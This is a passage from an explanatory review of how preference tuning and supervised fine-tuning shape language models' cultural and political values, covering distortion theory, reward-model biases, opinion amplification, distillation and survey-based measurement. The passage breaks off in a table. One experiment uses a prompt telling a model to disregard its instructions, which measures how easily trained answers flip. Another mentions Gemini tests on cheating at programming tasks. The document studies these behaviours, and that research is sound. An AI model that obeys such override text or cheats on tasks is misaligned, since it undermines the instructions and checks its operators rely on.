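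The secular reply beats each of the others 55% of the time. The gentle reply beats the secular one 45% of the time and the sermon every time, so its average win rate is 72.5%. If all pairs appear equally often, the reward model gives the gentle reply the highest score. Without the sermon, which is nobody's favourite, the secular reply would score highest.

When fitted to ratings from a mixed population, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by how often each beats a randomly chosen alternative. Halpern and colleagues explain that this resembles the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. The rule favours compromises that most people can accept, which seems attractive when, for example, a gentle reply is nobody's last choice. But a developer can change the winner, even by accident, by adding answers that one of the existing answers beats easily. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change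 the winner, and language models produce many of them.

The match with the Borda count is exact only if the reward model can give each answer any score. Real reward models use the same parameters to calculate all scores, so fitting one comparison can worsen the fit to another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple type of reward model can rank an answer below another that every rater liked less, though the proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

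Nash learning from human feedback compares answers in pairs instead of giving each one a single score. Its goal is a model whose answers would win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted model. In the example, the model would always give the secular reply if it were free to move away from the starting model, because a majority prefers that reply to each alternative. The method mixes several answers when majorities prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Such cycles can occur even if every rater is consistent. When there is no cycle, Nash learning can exclude a minority's preferred answers entirely. In the two-group example, A's 66% would become 100%.

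### How much average benefit can be lost

A choice between two answers doesn't record how much the rater cares, and no method can recover information that the ratings don't contain. Suppose the first answer would give 19% of users a benefit of 1 and everyone else nothing. The second would give the other 81% a benefit of 0.1 and the 19% nothing. If people choose more reliably when they care more, the 19% might pick the first answer 99% of the time, and the 81% might pick the second only 61% of the time. Each answer then wins about half of the comparisons, although the first gives an average benefit of 0.19 and the second only 0.08.

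Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large this kind of loss can be. They divide the best achievable average benefit by the average benefit the trained model delivers, and call the worst-case ratio the method's distortion. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means users might get only half of the possible benefit.

The model assumes that each answer gives each user a benefit between 0 and 1, that the raters are a random sample of users, and that comparisons are unlimited. Each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, using that rater's own benefits multiplied by c, the sharpness of choice. If raters pick an answer with benefit 0 over one with benefit 1 in 1% of comparisons, c is ln 99, or about 4.6.

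If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below c/2 when c is large. Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, which is about 2.34 at c = 4.6, so users get at least 43% of the best possible average. RLHF and DPO do worse. Their distortion lies between roughly c and a multiple of c² if training can move the model any distance from its starting point, with an upper limit of about 5.5 at c = 4.6. But if the model has to stay close, as it does in practice, their distortion can grow exponentially with c.

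The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those that the model can write. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never produces, so in practice the model chooses between two others, a plain one and a niche one. For 96% of users, the popular answer is worth 1, the plain one 0.22 and the niche one 0. For the other 4%, the niche answer is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0.

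At c = 4.6, the niche answer gets a higher score than the plain one because it beats the popular answer in 4.9% of comparisons, while the plain answer does so in 4.6%. RLHF then favours the niche answer, although the plain answer would give about five times as much benefit on average and would win 70% of direct comparisons against it. The reward model has learned mainly how each answer fares against the popular one, which the tuned model won't write.

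*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, makes this look much less alarming. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply analysed RLHF with a limit on extreme rewards and found that the exponential loss is not a general property of the method. When the compared answers come from the same distribution as the starting model's outputs, RLHF's distortion is at most a constant multiple of c, which is the best possible apart from the constant.

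When the distributions differ, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that the distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to c times the logarithm of the mismatch. If some answer is 1,000 times as common in the comparisons as in the model's outputs, instead of 10 times, the logarithm triples. The paper's plain-language summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The 2025 result therefore seems to be a reason to avoid badly matched comparison data, such as data from a very different model, rather than to give up RLHF.

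Developers can avoid the mismatch by having the starting model write the candidate answers. But Zhang and colleagues found that such answers often take the same stance. Distortion doesn't count this as a loss, because it compares the trained model only with other models that stay equally close to the starting model. If the starting model hardly ever writes a religious condolence, the best permitted model may hardly ever write one either. The theory also assumes that raters are a random sample of users, which rules out sampling failures.

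### Protecting the worst-served group

The average benefit can be high even when a minority is served badly. In the example with groups A and B, suppose everyone gets a benefit of 1 from their own group's answer and 0 from the other. Always giving A's answer then produces the best possible average, 0.7, and a perfect distortion of 1, but group B gets no benefit. Gölz and colleagues therefore call high average benefit necessary but not sufficient.

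Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to protect such groups. The method divides the raters into groups, fits a separate reward model to each, and trains the language model to raise the average reward of the group that scores lowest. In the example, the model would give each answer half of the time. Group B's benefit would rise from 0 to 0.5, group A's would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the average would fall from 0.7 to 0.5.

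The rule does not depend on the size of the groups. If group B were only 1% of the population, the model would still give B's answer half the time, and the average would fall from 0.99 to 0.5. Few people would want an assistant to work like this, at least when it could ask users which kind of answer they prefer. The rule makes more sense when the worst-served group is large, or when a bad answer seriously harms its members.

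A more practical problem is that small groups supply few ratings. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews, with a majority that preferred positive reviews and a minority that preferred concise ones. The method served the minority nearly as well as the majority only when the minority made up at least about 20% of the population. Below that, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate. A reward model's statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so a model trained on 1% of the ratings has about ten times the error of one trained on all of them.

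Mukherjee and colleagues therefore let the groups share part of a reward model. All ratings help it learn which features of an answer people care about, and each group's ratings determine how much weight those features get for that group. In their experiments, this improved the win rate over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20%. The method should work best when the groups care about similar things to different degrees, and less well for a minority that cares about something nobody else notices.

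Both methods also require somebody to define the groups. A model that protects the worst-served nationality may still serve religious people badly in every country. Software can instead sort raters by the pattern of their choices, but it needs enough choices from each person. Comparing groups is also difficult, because Bradley–Terry scores show only differences between answers. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores would fit its ratings equally well but could change which group appears worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues deal with this by restricting the form the scores can take, so the choice of the worst-served group depends partly on an assumption that can't be tested with the ratings.

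Developers could learn more by asking each rater for more than one comparison and recording which comparisons came from the same person. If two answers each win half of the time, the raters may all be indifferent, or they may belong to two equal groups with strong opposite preferences. Developers can't distinguish these cases with one comparison per person. If each person instead makes two comparisons between the same two kinds of answer, indifferent people would choose the same kind both times in 50% of cases, while people who choose their preferred kind 90% of the time would do so in 82% of cases. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out what types of people a population contains and in what proportions. A developer could then choose whether to protect the worst-off or maximise average satisfaction, but with only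 one comparison per person, the developer can't tell whether these aims conflict.

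## Training experiments on where a model's values come from

To test how a source of data affects a model, some researchers compare published versions of the model from before and after a stage of training. Others train many copies themselves that differ in only one respect. In most of these experiments, ratings influence a model's stances less than the example answers or the base model do. Ratings have much more influence when the rated answers clearly take different sides.

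### From base model to assistant

In 2024, Ryan and colleagues compared published versions of nine models built on Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The models are small and old by today's standards, but most of their developers had released the intermediate versions, so outsiders could see what each stage of training changed.

One test used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The model read each conversation up to the correct guess and had to supply the word. Base models were right only 5 to 8% of the time, and their accuracy differed by about 1 point between American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. Training the models as assistants raised accuracy for all three groups, but most for Americans, and the largest gap grew to 17 points. In one Mistral model, supervised fine-tuning alone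 widened the gap between American and Indian speakers from 1 point to 15, while preference tuning changed it much less.

The gap had to be small at first, because a model that gets 8% right for Americans cannot do more than 8 points worse for Indians. So the training made the models useful mainly to Americans, rather than taking away an ability that Indian and Nigerian speakers had benefited from.

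Results in other languages were better. Although the developers meant to build English assistants, Tülu 2, one of the Llama models, improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested and at question answering in six. Zephyr, a Mistral model, got worse at question answering in six of the nine. Ryan and colleagues traced the difference to the example answers in the models' SFT data. The table gives the approximate number of examples for each model.

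| Language | Tülu 2 | UltraChat (used for Zephyr) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.15 million (87%) | 1.46 million (99.9%) |
| Spanish | 33,100 (2.5%) | 880 (0.06%) |
| French | 31,000 (2.3%) | 360 (0.02%) |
| Korean | 23,300 (1.8%) | 4 |
| Japanese | 20,900 (1.6%) | 9 |
| German | 12,300 (0.9%) | 65 |
| Bengali | 71 (0.005%) | 0 |

About four fifths of Tülu's non-English examples came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users posted online. The mix of languages therefore depended largely on which users shared their chats. Few of these users wrote in Bengali, and all four of the main chat models got worse at answering Bengali questions.

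Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' before assistant training, but 3.5 points closer to Americans' afterwards. Agreement with Americans exceeded agreement with Jordanians by 0.3 points before training and 4.5 points afterwards. The gap between Americans and people in China grew from 1.4 points to 3.1. The models' agreement with Germans and Australians, relative to Americans, hardly changed.

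The figures for base models may not mean much. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave survey questions to three newer base models and found that each picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, whatever the subject, so they did not treat the answers as values. Ryan and colleagues used a less crude method, based on the probabilities of all the options, but some of the apparent shift towards America could still come from models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

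They also tested the reward model for Starling, another assistant built on Mistral, using 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. For each question, the reward model scored the same reply with each of 181 countries filled in. On average, it ranked the United States above every country except Morocco. For about twenty countries, its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking American adults gave in a 2017 Gallup poll. Yet the assistant trained with this reward model ranked countries differently. Its ranking closely matched those of other models built on Mistral, while the rankings of models built on Llama 2 resembled one another.

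Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that don't come up in preference tuning. If no prompt is about countries, the reward model never scores an answer about them, and the language model keeps whatever ranking of countries it learned earlier. A skewed reward model is therefore a warning sign, but judging its effect also requires knowing which prompts the developers used.

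### Example answers and ordinary ratings

Ryan and colleagues used other people's models, so several factors often changed at once. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained their own models in *Value Drifts*. They started from four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and saved copies throughout training. Each copy answered 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92.

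Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of mostly practical tasks. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Alpaca left that share almost unchanged but raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. Both changes were towards the most common stance in the training data. On the topics tested, 72% of WildChat's examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them a position on immigration.

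Bhatia and colleagues then continued training the models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using RLHF, DPO and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. The models' stances mostly stayed close to what they were after SFT. With UltraFeedback, for instance, support on abortion questions rose by 5 to 11 points, depending on the method. The paper describes such changes as minimal, which understates at least one of them, since SimPO raised support on climate questions by 27 points.

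This is likely because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, much like the answers that Zhang and colleagues sampled from a single model. UltraFeedback also has little cultural material. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) counted cultural markers in training data and found the most in web text, fewer in an SFT dataset, fewer still in UltraFeedback, and the fewest in data for training models to reason. Most of the remaining markers concerned cultural facts rather than what people value.

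To test the effect of ratings when the rated answers contrast more clearly, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained some model copies to prefer the supportive answers and others to prefer the opposed ones. In training towards support, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. In training towards opposition, DPO moved the model only partway, because SFT had made opposed answers rare and DPO discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

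RLHF changed support by 2 points at most, even with these data. The small effect is probably due more to the settings than to the method, because stances moved further when Bhatia and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the Meta study, reinforcement learning on answers with diverse values considerably shifted a much larger Llama model, although that model had first been trained to imitate the preferred answers.

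### What reward models inherit

A developer usually builds a reward model by training an existing language model to predict raters' choices, so the reward model starts with whatever the language model learned from its text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. The researchers had each model score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

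Psychologists distinguish words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", from words about communion, such as "love" and "family". The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When asked for the worst thing, the models showed the reverse pattern, as one would expect if the rankings reflect something about values and not just familiarity with certain words.

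The effect size was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the higher group would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time. The two families were also similar in that communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring words. The average Gemma-based model had five communion words and no agency words in its top ten, and the average Llama-based model had 3.7 and 2.3.

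These ten models had different developers and data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of models, each with one built on a small Llama and one on a small Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, and with 77,000 comparisons it narrowed only over roughly the first third of training. Across runs with different amounts of data, it took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap, less than half the number in Community Alignment.

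That number is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and it still differed from the Llama-based model after training on about 100,000 comparisons. Another published pair of reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, still differed after more than 630,000. Its developers used a technique that preserves the base model's abilities and may also have preserved its leanings.

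The same difference appears in the base models, before anyone has trained them on ratings. To measure it, Christian and colleagues ran the mathematics of preference tuning backwards. Tuning multiplies the probability of an answer by a factor that grows with its score, so the ratio between two models' probabilities can be read as the score that would turn one into the other. If Gemma writes a word with probability p and Llama writes it with probability q, they calculate

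½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

The first factor keeps words that neither model would write from dominating the measure. Of more than 85,000 possible answers to the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" had the highest score in a comparison of two small models. "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. The difference also holds for larger models. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma assistants with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

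The pattern also doesn't match the developers' nationalities. In this respect, Google's Gemma resembles the Chinese model Qwen more than it resembles Llama, which comes from Meta, another American company. One-word answers are also a limited test, since a reward model that scores "Love" above "Freedom" might still score two condolences equally. But the identical training runs show that two developers could buy the same ratings and end up with reward models that give higher scores to different answers.

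### Amplifying an imbalance

The theory of averaging predicts that preference tuning can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in a model's answers. Liu and colleagues tested something similar in October 2026, using opinions in known proportions. They took questions from American surveys on which two groups' most common answers were on opposite sides, comparing Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everybody else. The study concerns how training handles an imbalance of opinion. It does not test differences between countries, because all the groups are American.

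The researchers made 25 paraphrases of each question in half of the set, and paired some with one group's answer and the rest with the other group's. They made eleven mixtures, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in five ways, using SFT, DPO and GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training reinforces those that score above their average. When training had several stages, the earlier stages used a balanced mixture.

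A Llama model trained on an SFT mixture with 60% Democratic answers sided with Democrats on 72% of the questions. It amplified the imbalance, meaning its answers were more lopsided than its training data. The table averages Liu and colleagues' results over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight mixtures that were neither balanced nor entirely one-sided. Completely one-sided answers would give 25 points, and a negative number means the answers were less lopsided than the data.

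| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +13 | −9 |

On questions not covered in training, the models still leaned towards the larger group but rarely amplified the imbalance. Adding up to five times as many ordinary exam questions to the SFT data only slightly reduced amplification on the covered questions.

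Some of the amplification arises because Liu and colleagues counted only each model's most likely answer. If 60% of all paraphrases are randomly assigned the Democratic answer, about 85% of questions will have a Democratic majority among their 25 paraphrases. A model that learned every question's proportions perfectly would therefore have the Democratic answer as its top choice on about 85% of questions. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank, especially for SFT, but did not disappear. The first measure is still relevant to users who get one answer, because they mostly see the most likely one.

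Training models to write out their reasoning before answering largely removed the amplification. These models gave answers roughly in proportion to their data, so a mixture with 80% of one group's opinions still produced a strong lean toward that group, but roughly the same lean as in the data. This finding is relevant to current assistants because many of them reason before they reply.

A more serious problem is that the models may have learned where answers appear in the list instead of learning opinions. When Liu and colleagues listed the same options in reverse order, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too. For example, a model that had learned to answer "4" to a question about gun laws would keep answering "4" even when that number stood for the opposite view. The paper's figures are therefore good evidence about how training exaggerates a pattern, but weaker evidence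 about values.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, avoided this problem by presenting the options in both orders and averaging the results. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, each matching one end of a cultural scale, such as individualism versus collectivism. The scales come from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, whose six dimensions are an alternative to the Inglehart–Welzel map. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one end of each scale and kept all questions about work and family out of training.

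With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions, including those about work and family. As training continued, they also took that side when answering in their own words. They generalised much more widely than the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The training was completely one-sided, and one rule, such as "choose the individualist action", fitted every question on a scale, whereas no simple rule covers American party opinion on many unrelated issues.

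The models also became worse at following instructions to answer from the opposite perspective. An individualist model, told to answer as a collectivist would, increasingly picked the individualist action anyway. This was mostly an inability rather than a refusal, since the model also often answered wrong when asked which of the two actions was the collectivist one. Extra training on this recognition task alone restored much of the ability without changing the default very much. The experiment suggests that enough one-sided training can weaken an assistant's usual ability to write from perspectives other than its default. A user in a minority could then ask for an answer from their own perspective and still not get it.

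### Undoing a learned preference

Liu and colleagues tested whether more training could correct the political lean of Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99%. A second round of SFT with a roughly balanced mixture brought all of them to the middle, but DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started. A model first trained only on Republican answers became neutral when 70% of the DPO examples favoured the Democratic answer.

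GRPO could not move that model to the middle with any mixture, even one that rewarded only the Democratic answer. After one-sided SFT, the model hardly ever wrote the Democratic answer, so there was almost nothing to reward. Sequences that combined DPO and GRPO also often failed. When GRPO came last, four to eight of the eleven starting models never reached the middle, depending on the base model.

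The training sequence that ended with GRPO amplified its data least. It adds little imbalance of its own but tends to preserve an existing one, so a developer can't assume that the training method with the least amplification is neutral.

Two models can also give the same answers but differ in how easily a user can change those answers. In one test, the prompt told the model to disregard its instructions and give the other side's answer. Among the models trained in two stages, this flipped 58% of answers in those that were neutral after both stages, 39% in those that went from neutral to Democratic, and 14% in those that were Democratic after both. A survey of the finished models would not have distinguished the last two groups. These are again multiple-choice answers, so the exact percentages would probably differ in conversation.

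### Passing preferences to other models

Developers often use distillation, which means training a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues checked whether this passes on the teacher's opinions even when the answers are unrelated to those opinions. They took pairs of teachers with opposite leanings and had each answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, a general knowledge exam or a set of school mathematics problems. They then trained students from three model families to reproduce the answers.

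Students of the two teachers differed on average in the same direction as the teachers, whether Liu and colleagues sorted the results by training sequence, test, pair of groups or student family. The teachers were 63 points apart on the questions covered in their opinion training, but their students were only 1.5 to 5.6 points apart on average, or 2 to 9% of the teachers' difference.

The transfer from the common-sense test could simply reflect students copying a habit of choosing certain numbers. Its options were numbered 1 and 2, like the survey options, and opinion training had changed how often some teachers picked "1" by up to 65 points. This explains less of the transfer from the exam, which used letters, and from the mathematics problems, which had no options. Even so, the students' opinions were measured with numbered options, and effects this small need testing in ordinary conversation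 before anyone relies on them.

Transfer of this kind would make it hard to clean a dataset by reading it, because the examples that carry a trait would not need to mention it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports a related difficulty with Gemini models, where removing examples with an undesirable trait from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits studied include confusion about the date and expressions of negative emotion, but not cultural values.

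### Which source matters when

These results are more consistent than they first appear. A data source seems to shape a model's values on a subject only if it covers that subject and favours one stance over another. UltraFeedback covers immigration but rarely contrasts two positions on it, so models keep the stances they learned in SFT. Starling's reward model had strong preferences among countries, but those preferences were relevant to few of its training prompts, so Starling kept Mistral's ranking. Bhatia's synthetic pairs and Dierking's cultural questions covered the relevant subjects and contrasted stances on them, and they changed models' values substantially.

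Christian's reward models also show that even good ratings leave some of the base model's values in place where there are too few comparisons to override them.

Preference data can still matter a good deal even though example answers matter more, because preference data can influence the example answers. WildChat's neutral answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already tuned on human ratings. Bhatia and colleagues think GPT-3.5's habit of giving neutral, refusal-like replies explains the dataset's neutrality. An open model that imitates WildChat may therefore be indirectly acquiring the judgements of raters whom another company hired years earlier. In an experiment that begins with SFT, this appears as the influence of example answers.

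It is uncertain how far these results apply to the leading commercial models. Most of the models trained in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer and went through one or two short rounds of training on public data, while large developers use many rounds and private data. A company that writes comparisons specifically about values, for instance from a constitution, could have much more contrast in its preference data than UltraFeedback has. Results don't always carry over even between small models. In experiments with Arabic, Japanese and Chinese data, *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) found that the same way of selecting examples could improve one model's performance on cultural tests and worsen another's.

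The best evidence from large models is Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from 2026. The team applied only SFT to the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the released products. The SFT-only models behaved very similarly to the released ones on tests of refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. This agrees, at a far larger scale, with Bhatia's finding that SFT largely determines a model's values. But the tests covered safety, not cultural values, and the team warns against assuming that other companies' models, or later versions of Gemini, work the same way.

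These experiments varied the stance of the answers, the party whose opinions the answers matched, or the base model. None varied only the raters' country. To measure the effect of nationality itself, a developer would have to show raters in, say, Nigeria and the United States the same set of answers, with enough difference between the answers, and train two otherwise identical models on the two groups' choices. The developer would then compare the difference between those models with the difference between models trained on two random halves of the American raters.

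## Survey tests of finished models

Outsiders can't retrain OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on different data, so they mostly study the finished products. The usual method is to give a model a questionnaire meant for people and see whose answers it matches. Since 2023, such tests have repeatedly found that models answer more like people in rich Western countries than like most of the world. It is less clear from these tests how close the match is or what causes it.

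### From answers to a place on the map

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built one of the first large tests, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it in each of 60 American groups. Their score, on which 1 is a perfect match, takes the order of the answers into account, so a model that answers "a fair amount" when people answer "a great deal" loses less than one that answers "not at all".

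"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Models tuned on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, but this didn't always mean they matched those people better than untuned models did. OpenAI's base model davinci had an agreement score of 0.77 with both very conservative and liberal Americans, while the tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 with very conservative Americans and 0.72 with liberals. The tuned model probably matched both groups worse because it often put nearly all its probability on one answer, while large groups of people are more divided. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

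Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison across countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their test, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The one model they tested, from Anthropic, gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Even for these places, the match could be poor. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, although 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

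Durmus and colleagues also asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. This brought its answers closer to that country's on average, but the answers sometimes reflected stereotypes. When asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%. About 31% of Russians had chosen that answer, as had a similar share of Americans. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

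Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. The map is based on ten survey questions, and they had 393,536 human responses to these questions from 2005 to 2022. They told each model to answer as "an average human being" and to reply only with a number or an option. They repeated the questions with other wordings of the prompt, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results.

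To make the ten answers comparable, they subtracted the human average from each one and divided by the human standard deviation. They then multiplied the results by weights from the human data and added them up, once for each axis. Finally, they rescaled the two sums, P₁ and P₂, to fit the published map:

x = 1.81 × P₁ + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × P₂ − 0.01.

The x-axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the y-axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The straight-line distance between a model's point and a country's point measures how much they differ on these two dimensions.

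The May 2024 version of GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five GPT models leaned towards self-expression, and as a group they were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They differed in how secular they were, with some quite secular and others near the world average. Taken literally as the answers of an average human being, their responses were inaccurate, because average answers worldwide differ from Finland's.

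Naming a country in the prompt brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of the countries on the map and cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

### How much of the position is noise

The two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so two respondents at the same point can disagree about a lot. A model's point also depends on how researchers ask the questions. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured this by repeating the test on twelve models between May and July 2026, using a map based on 88 countries. They gave instructions in three tones (neutral, friendly and combative), each in ten wordings, and also asked the same question ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance.

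They could place ten of the twelve models. The table gives each model's position with the neutral tone and the share of the ten questions on which, by their measure, noise exceeded signal.

| Model | Developer's country | Survival to self-expression (x) | Traditional to secular (y) | Noise exceeds signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 | 60% |
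| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 20% |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 90% |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 | 10% |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 | 50% |

All ten models are on the self-expression side. The four Chinese models average 2.8 on that axis and the other six 3.1, so the developer's country makes little difference. The exact positions seem unreliable, though. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini belong to the same model family, yet they are about 3 units apart, roughly three quarters of the distance Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units.

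For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models.

Each term in the ratio is a standard deviation. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 valid model-question pairs (42%). The abortion question was the least reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, but the standard deviation was 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, so most of the changes were small.

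The 42% depends on two choices in the formula. Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.5 between runs and 1.0 between wordings, while the models' averages vary by 1.2. Adding the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives a ratio of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. But independent sources of noise partly cancel out, so the usual formula combines them as √(0.5² + 1.0²), or about 1.12, which lowers the ratio to 0.93. Nguyen and Ahmad chose simple addition to get an upper bound.

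The second choice matters more, because their "signal" is the spread between models, not countries. The ratio therefore measures how well the test can tell one model from another. If countries' averages on this question vary by 2, even the larger noise figure is only three quarters of that, so a model can fail this check and still be clearly closer to Swedes than to Jordanians.

Of the other two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused to answer about national pride. These questions help separate countries on the map, so the refusals remove some of the most useful information. Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can also make the answers noisier. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, that question became the noisiest of the ten.

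A model's survey answers can be steady and still mean something different from a person's. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Meyer and others gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often contain statements worded in opposite directions. People who agreed with a statement tended to disagree with its opposite, so the correlations between the two kinds of statement were strongly negative. Among models the correlations ran from +0.61 to +0.81, which means that models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too.

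A similar tendency, choosing high numbers, could distort the map. On the ten-point scales, high numbers mean that homosexuality is justifiable but also that God is important, so a model with this tendency would look both tolerant and religious. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, four models always gave homosexuality a 10, and three of them landed on the traditional side of the map. That result is consistent with a tendency to choose high numbers but doesn't prove it.

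Matching a country's average answers is also a low standard. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reproduce how people's opinions go together, such as whether supporters of one policy tend to oppose another. It tested Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and versions of it tuned on posts by particular groups. The tuned versions came closer to the groups' answers on single questions, but neither they nor Phi-3 instructed to play a group member reproduced the links between answers to different questions.

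### Questions in other languages

Tao and colleagues suggested three possible causes of the Western lean: the English prompts, the mix of training text, and the values of American developers. The first is the easiest to test, because researchers can translate the questionnaire.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four large models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages, covering thirteen countries. They tried each question in translation only, then with the user's country added, then with an instruction to answer as a person from that country, and then as a request to predict what such a person would say. The table, calculated from their July 2026 results, shows what percentage of the gap between the model's English answers and the local population's answers each method closed. A negative number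 means the gap grew.

| Model | Translation only | User's country | Playing a local person | Predicting a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
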